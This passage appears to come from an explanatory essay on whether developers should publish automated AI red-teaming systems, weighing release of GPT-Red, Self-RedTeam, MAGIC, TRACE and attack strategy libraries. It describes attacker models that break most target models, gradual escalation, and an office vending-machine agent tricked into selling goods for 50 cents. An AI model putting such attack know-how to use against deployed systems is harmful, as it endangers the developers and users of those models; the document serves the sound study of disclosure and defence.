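Researchers disagree about how much of their attack systems to release. OpenAI published GPT-Red's training method and examples of its attacks but did not release the model. OpenAI says it wants to keep abilities it deliberately trained into GPT-Red away from malicious users. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model works too well to release. GPT-Red could break nearly every model it was tested against, up to GPT-5.5. Training on its attacks helps protect GPT-5.6 but does not protect older models still in use.

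Liu and colleagues released the code for Self-RedTeam. They acknowledge that people could use its attacks against less secure models, but argue that finding weaknesses is necessary to fix them and that an efficient method makes safety training accessible to more developers. The code for MAGIC is also public. *TRACE* offers its conversations under a research-only licence, with refusals in place of the replies that should not have been given.

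Publication also lets others check results. Studies have reported very different success rates for the same attack on the same model, and outsiders need the code and settings to find out why. Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce GPT-Red's 84% result, and smaller developers can't use GPT-Red to test their own models.

The case for withholding a strategy library is that attackers need to add little of their own to use it. The attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' study needed only a page of expert instructions, and a library can help an attacker model that wasn't used to build it. Developers can retrain the models they host, but they can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On the other hand, the criminals in the Cisco Talos logs had considerable success with simple lies and uncensored models, so withholding a library would have made little difference to them.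 Withholding it would matter more for closed models on which simple lies no longer work.

The case for secrecy is strongest for trained attacker models and attack libraries that work on current models with little further effort. It is much weaker for descriptions of methods, results and defensive training data, which other developers need and which give attackers less to use directly. Delaying publication can also help when developers have a specific flaw to fix. After GPT-Red tricked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into selling goods for 50 cents, OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards began. Delay helps less against a general strategy such as gradual escalation, which no single fix can remove.
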